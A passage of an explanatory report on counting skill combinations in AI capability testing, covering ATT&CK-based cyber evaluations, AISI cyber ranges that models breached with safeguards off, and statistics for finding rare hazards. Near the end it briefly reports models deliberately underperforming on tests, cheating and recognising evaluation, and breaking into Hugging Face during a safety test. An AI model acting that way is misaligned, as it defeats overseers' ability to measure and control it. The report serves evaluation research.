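The number is so small because the training tasks need only include every operation at every step. The chance that a particular operation never appears at a particular step in 83 random tasks is 0.9^83, or about 0.016%. There are 40 combinations of operation and step, so the chance that at least one is missing is less than 1%. A covering array of strength one is enough, and most pairs of operations could be absent from the training tasks.

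The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Every task must have this step-by-step structure, with a limited number of operations that produce measurably different results. The learner must see the result of each step, not only the final answer. The training tasks must be an even, random sample, with unlimited examples of each, and the learner also needs a few examples of the new task. The theorem proves only that a suitable learner exists, not that a language model is one.

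The researchers therefore trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks of this kind. In one task, the network was given strings of 15 zeros and ones and had to determine whether certain secret positions contained an odd number of ones. After training on about 122 choices of secret positions, it was more than 95% accurate on the others, which numbered more than 6,000 when there were seven secret positions. This worked only when the training examples included the intermediate steps. In a smaller version without them, the network did only slightly better than chance.

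The theory fitted less well when the task was to translate a word through a chain of languages. The number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the chain's length, much faster than the formula predicts. The researchers suggest that small errors accumulated from one translation to the next.

The network's accuracy on tasks missing from the training data depended more on which tasks were missing than on how many. Choosing three secret positions out of ten gives 120 possible tasks. When the researchers left out the eight tasks in which positions 4 and 6 were both secret, the network scored 96.2% on those tasks. When they left out the 20 tasks in which position 5 was the second secret position, it scored 45.6%, about the same as guessing. The training data included tasks with position 5 as the first or third secret position, but training on these did not carry over to the missing tasks.

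If testers listed "using position 5" as one skill, they would count this as a skill the network already had, but a separate entry for each step would show the gap. So even a theorem that makes most combinations redundant depends on listing skills at the right level of detail.

The theorem also assumes that the learner trains on complete multi-step tasks. *When Skills Fail to Compose* instead trained digit operations separately, and they worked well alone but rarely together.

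### Able to combine, but not safe to leave untested

If a model generalizes as well as the theorem allows, a tester can predict that it will succeed on thousands of combinations that nobody has tried. This is good for a product, but it also means the model can probably do any harmful combinations among them. For those, the tester could reasonably assume the ability instead of testing it, and spend the time checking whether the model refuses or other safeguards stop it.

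Good results on individual skills are also weak evidence that their combination is harmless. An agent can leak a private file without making an error in either reading the file or sending the data. SkillReact could stop at pairs only because it defined every hazard in terms of pairs. Without such a definition, someone has to decide what counts as a harmful result before a test can reveal one.

For each test, testers need to know what the right result would be, which is known in software testing as the oracle problem. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as the most glaring practical difficulty and note that 1,000 sets of test inputs are of little help without the expected results. A simple approach is to check only whether the program crashes, but a harmful answer from a language model usually looks like any other successful answer. A covering array can therefore shorten the list of tests without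 making the results easier to judge.

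## What evaluators of dangerous capabilities count before a release

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually decide in advance what a harmful result would look like. In a directed safety test, according to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), evaluators choose a target such as a risk of harm, turn it into something they can measure, and then measure it. They may use a list of skills, but they seldom draw random combinations from it as Skill-Mix does. Cyberattacks are a good example because security companies keep detailed records of real attacks and several evaluators have published their counts.

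### From 12,000 cases to 50 challenges

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) combined records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks with records of other security breaches. From these they picked seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They favoured types that are common, do a lot of damage and could become easier with AI.

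The evaluators divided an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. They then used breach records and experts' estimates to look for bottlenecks, which are stages that require a lot of time, money or expertise. A model that makes a bottleneck easy could let many more people carry out the attack, whereas help with a stage that is already easy matters less. They chose 50 challenges that test the abilities needed at these bottlenecks.

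The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues summarizes attack techniques in 32 entries spread over seven stages. An attacker who used one entry at each stage could choose among 30,720 chains. Choosing any seven entries, regardless of stage, gives C(32,7) = 3,365,856 sets. Rodriguez and colleagues did not try to test all these combinations. They assumed that an attack usually fails at its hardest stage, so a tester learns most by testing that stage.

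Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges in early 2025, including one of the 12 hardest. That score is now out of date, but the analysis also showed that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected abilities such as evading detection. Working back from real attacks can therefore reveal gaps in a test suite. But the 12,000 cases record what people tried with the models of the time, so they may underrepresent attack stages where those models were useless. The breach records should partly correct for this.

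In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) worked with four security experts to choose nine attack scenarios. They split each attack into steps and estimated the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Murray and colleagues criticise evaluators for testing capabilities in isolation and so missing how these interact. The argument from skill combinations rests on the same concern, but they address it by modelling the nine scenarios in detail rather than by sampling more combinations.

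The lists of seven types and nine scenarios are both short, and neither gives the correct count of cyberattacks. Evaluators have to choose what makes two attacks the same, just as they have to choose what makes two skills the same.

### ATT&CK, a list with three levels

Both teams use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. Its top level consists of tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network ("Initial Access"). Each tactic has techniques, such as phishing, and many techniques have sub-techniques, such as phishing with an attachment. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives these numbers for company networks:

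| Level | N | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 1,365 |
| Techniques | 227 | 107,734,200 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 2,166,095,001 |

The last row leaves out techniques that have no sub-techniques, so a complete list at the most detailed level would be longer. ATT&CK also has separate lists for mobile devices and industrial control systems, each with 12 tactics and 78 techniques.

The maintainers sometimes change how finely they divide tactics. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), they split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". This increased the number of tactics from 14 to 15 and the number of possible sets of four from 1,001 to 1,365, although attackers had not changed what they do. An attacker who only hides now uses one of the two new tactics, and one who also disables security software uses both, so the new tactics are variants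 in some attacks and components in others.

A complete attack can use most of the 15 tactics, and at this level a larger k can mean fewer combinations. There are 6,435 sets of seven tactics but only 455 sets of 12, because choosing 12 tactics is the same as choosing which three to leave out. The count grows with k only while k is less than about half of N.

Evaluators can use ATT&CK as a checklist and test each technique once, which takes at least 227 tests. Testing every set of four techniques would take 108 million. The checklist shows which parts of an attack nobody has tested, but a model that can do each part may still fail to complete an attack.

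### Testing a whole attack at once

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

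In a long chain, a small improvement in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing three times in ten would imply 96.3% success at each step, and finishing six times in ten would imply 98.4%. AISI later found that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain that increase, but the newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

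AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security and, unlike the earlier ranges, no way in planted by the designers, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, and they had to find their own route. With their cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

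Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

This kind of test avoids much of the problem of counting combinations. The evaluators specify the harmful outcome, and the model searches for a combination of abilities that achieves it. Nobody has to list the model's skills or guess which four matter together, so the test doesn't depend on N or k. Success is also easy to judge, since the model either gains control of the research systems or doesn't.

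The result applies to one network and one goal. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy, but they don't provide a similarly precise estimate for other networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons a real company might be harder to attack. The range had automated protection but no staff or AI responding to the intrusion, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services.

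Other evaluators combine narrow tests with complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on end-to-end scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a third set of tests, on real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". A tester who ran only the narrow challenges might have overestimated what the model could do.

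Companies also define their safety thresholds by outcomes. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The definition does not include the number of skills such an attack would need. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

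### Three aims that need different numbers of tests

A large number of combinations hardly matters when a tester wants to estimate a model's average ability, which is why Skill-Mix needed only 100 random draws. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which saves computing costs by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. That makes sense for an average, but a tester looking for a rare failure could stop too early.

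Finding a hazard is harder. If a share p of all combinations is hazardous, and a tester tries n of them at random, the chance of missing every hazard is

(1 − p)^n

If the share of combinations that are hazardous, p, is 1%, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of finding a hazardous one. For small p, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/p. If one of the 4,082,925 sets of four Skill-Mix skills is hazardous, a tester needs about 12 million random tests to have that chance of finding it. This is more than the number of sets because random draws repeat. A tester who never repeated a set would need about 3.9 million tests.

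These counts assume that a hazardous combination causes harm every time someone tests it. If it causes harm in only one attempt out of ten, testers need about 3,000 tests instead of 300.

The formula doesn't contain N, but the definition of a skill can still change p. Suppose a tester splits each of the 101 skills into ten variants. The one hazardous set then becomes 10,000 sets of variants, and the total number of sets also grows by a factor of about 10,000. The effect on p depends on how many of the new sets are hazardous.

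| Hazardous sets among the 10,000 | Share of all sets | Random tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 4.1 million | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 41 million | 122 million |
| 1 | 1 in 41 billion | 122 billion |

A longer list of skills makes a hazard harder to find only if the hazard depends on the distinctions the list adds. In the first row, the hazard is the same whichever variants are used, so splitting the skills doesn't affect the tester. In the second row, the hazard requires a particular variant of one skill, such as writing in one of ten languages. In the last row, it requires a particular variant of each of the four skills.

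Testers can also sample real users' requests rather than draw from a list. In that case, p is the share of requests that lead to harm, so rewording a skill list doesn't change it. Threat-based evaluators instead try to choose tests with a much higher p. They don't need to know exactly which attack will work, because a suite of 50 tests has a 95% chance of finding a hazard if about 6% of tests chosen this way would reveal one.

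Showing that there is no hazard is much more demanding. If 300 random tests find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. If users then make a million similar requests, up to 10,000 could still be hazardous. Three million clean tests would lower the limit to one in a million, but not to zero. To rule out every hazard, a tester has to try every combination or have a reason why the untested ones must be safe, as SkillReact had for sets of more than two skills.

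*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes an intermediate option: estimating how bad the worst untested cases will be. For each test question, the researchers measure the probability, however small, that the model produces a harmful answer. They then track how the highest probabilities rise as the number of questions grows. From 1,000 questions, for example, they can compare the top 1% with the top 0.1% and extrapolate to the worst question among 100,000. This uses information that a simple count of failures ignores. However, the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test questions, and they presumably work less well if users' requests differ from those questions.

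### Harms that nobody listed

Evaluators who start from known threats can miss unknown ones because, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, they don't test for failures they haven't anticipated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that AI models learn from very different data than people do, and might find ways to cause harm that no human expert would think of. For instance, a model trained on genetic data as well as text might recognise a biological threat that biologists have missed.

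This is a serious objection to relying on threat lists alone, but sampling from a skill list would only partly answer it. Testing a random combination might reveal an unexpected harm, but the tester would still have to recognise it, and the list may lack the relevant skill.

Zero Energy suggests a better partial answer. AISI did not know in advance how a model would get in, so the test could reveal an unforeseen method, though not an unforeseen goal. General ability can also serve as a warning. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes models increasingly gain cyberattack skills as a by-product of improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a jump in ordinary programming scores gives evaluators a reason to look for new dangers before they know what those are.

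Weidinger and colleagues conclude that testing will always miss some harms, and recommend monitoring models after release and being ready to restrict or withdraw them. That advice is sound however many skills testers list.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might succeed with better tools or instructions. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

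Testing more combinations would not have fixed the first test, because its designers had already chosen the right task but got the wrong answer about what the model could do. In the formula for finding a hazard, they overestimated the chance that a test reveals a hazard when it is there. If that chance is zero under the testers' setup, they will not find the hazard however many tests they run.

The size of the problem depends on whether the ability might be used by people or by the model itself. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle get a reliable answer if they were better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators sometimes have an advantage. AISI, for example, had access to a version without safeguards. Dangerous actions by the model itself are harder to rule out, since a model could deliberately do badly on a test. The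 former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them.

The Astra models may be able to do more than their successes on Zero Energy show. Zorz reports that AISI said better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under these conditions, but it might be able to break into such a network under different ones.

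### Days to test and months to build

Evaluators often have little time with a model before its release. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said it chose automated tests early on partly because it often has only a short time to study a model before release. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks. They may also have to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. AISI ran its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November.

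For Zero Energy, running the model cost less than the rest of the work. At the median cost of $168 per run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and take roughly four days with 50 networks running in parallel. Twelve million runs would cost about $2 billion.

Running the test 300 times on Zero Energy would give a very precise success rate for that network but leave every other network untested. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, so a team that built 300 such networks one after another would need 125 years. Much simpler tests take less time, but they are less like a real attack.

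Material for difficult tests can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. If each challenge needed its own flaw, the flaws for a suite of 300 challenges would cost $15 million to $30 million, not including the cost of running models.

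A test can also become too easy for models while its designers are building it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have more than doubled during the five months spent on Zero Energy.

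Testing before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside evaluators should start work before training ends, because a capable, misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests.
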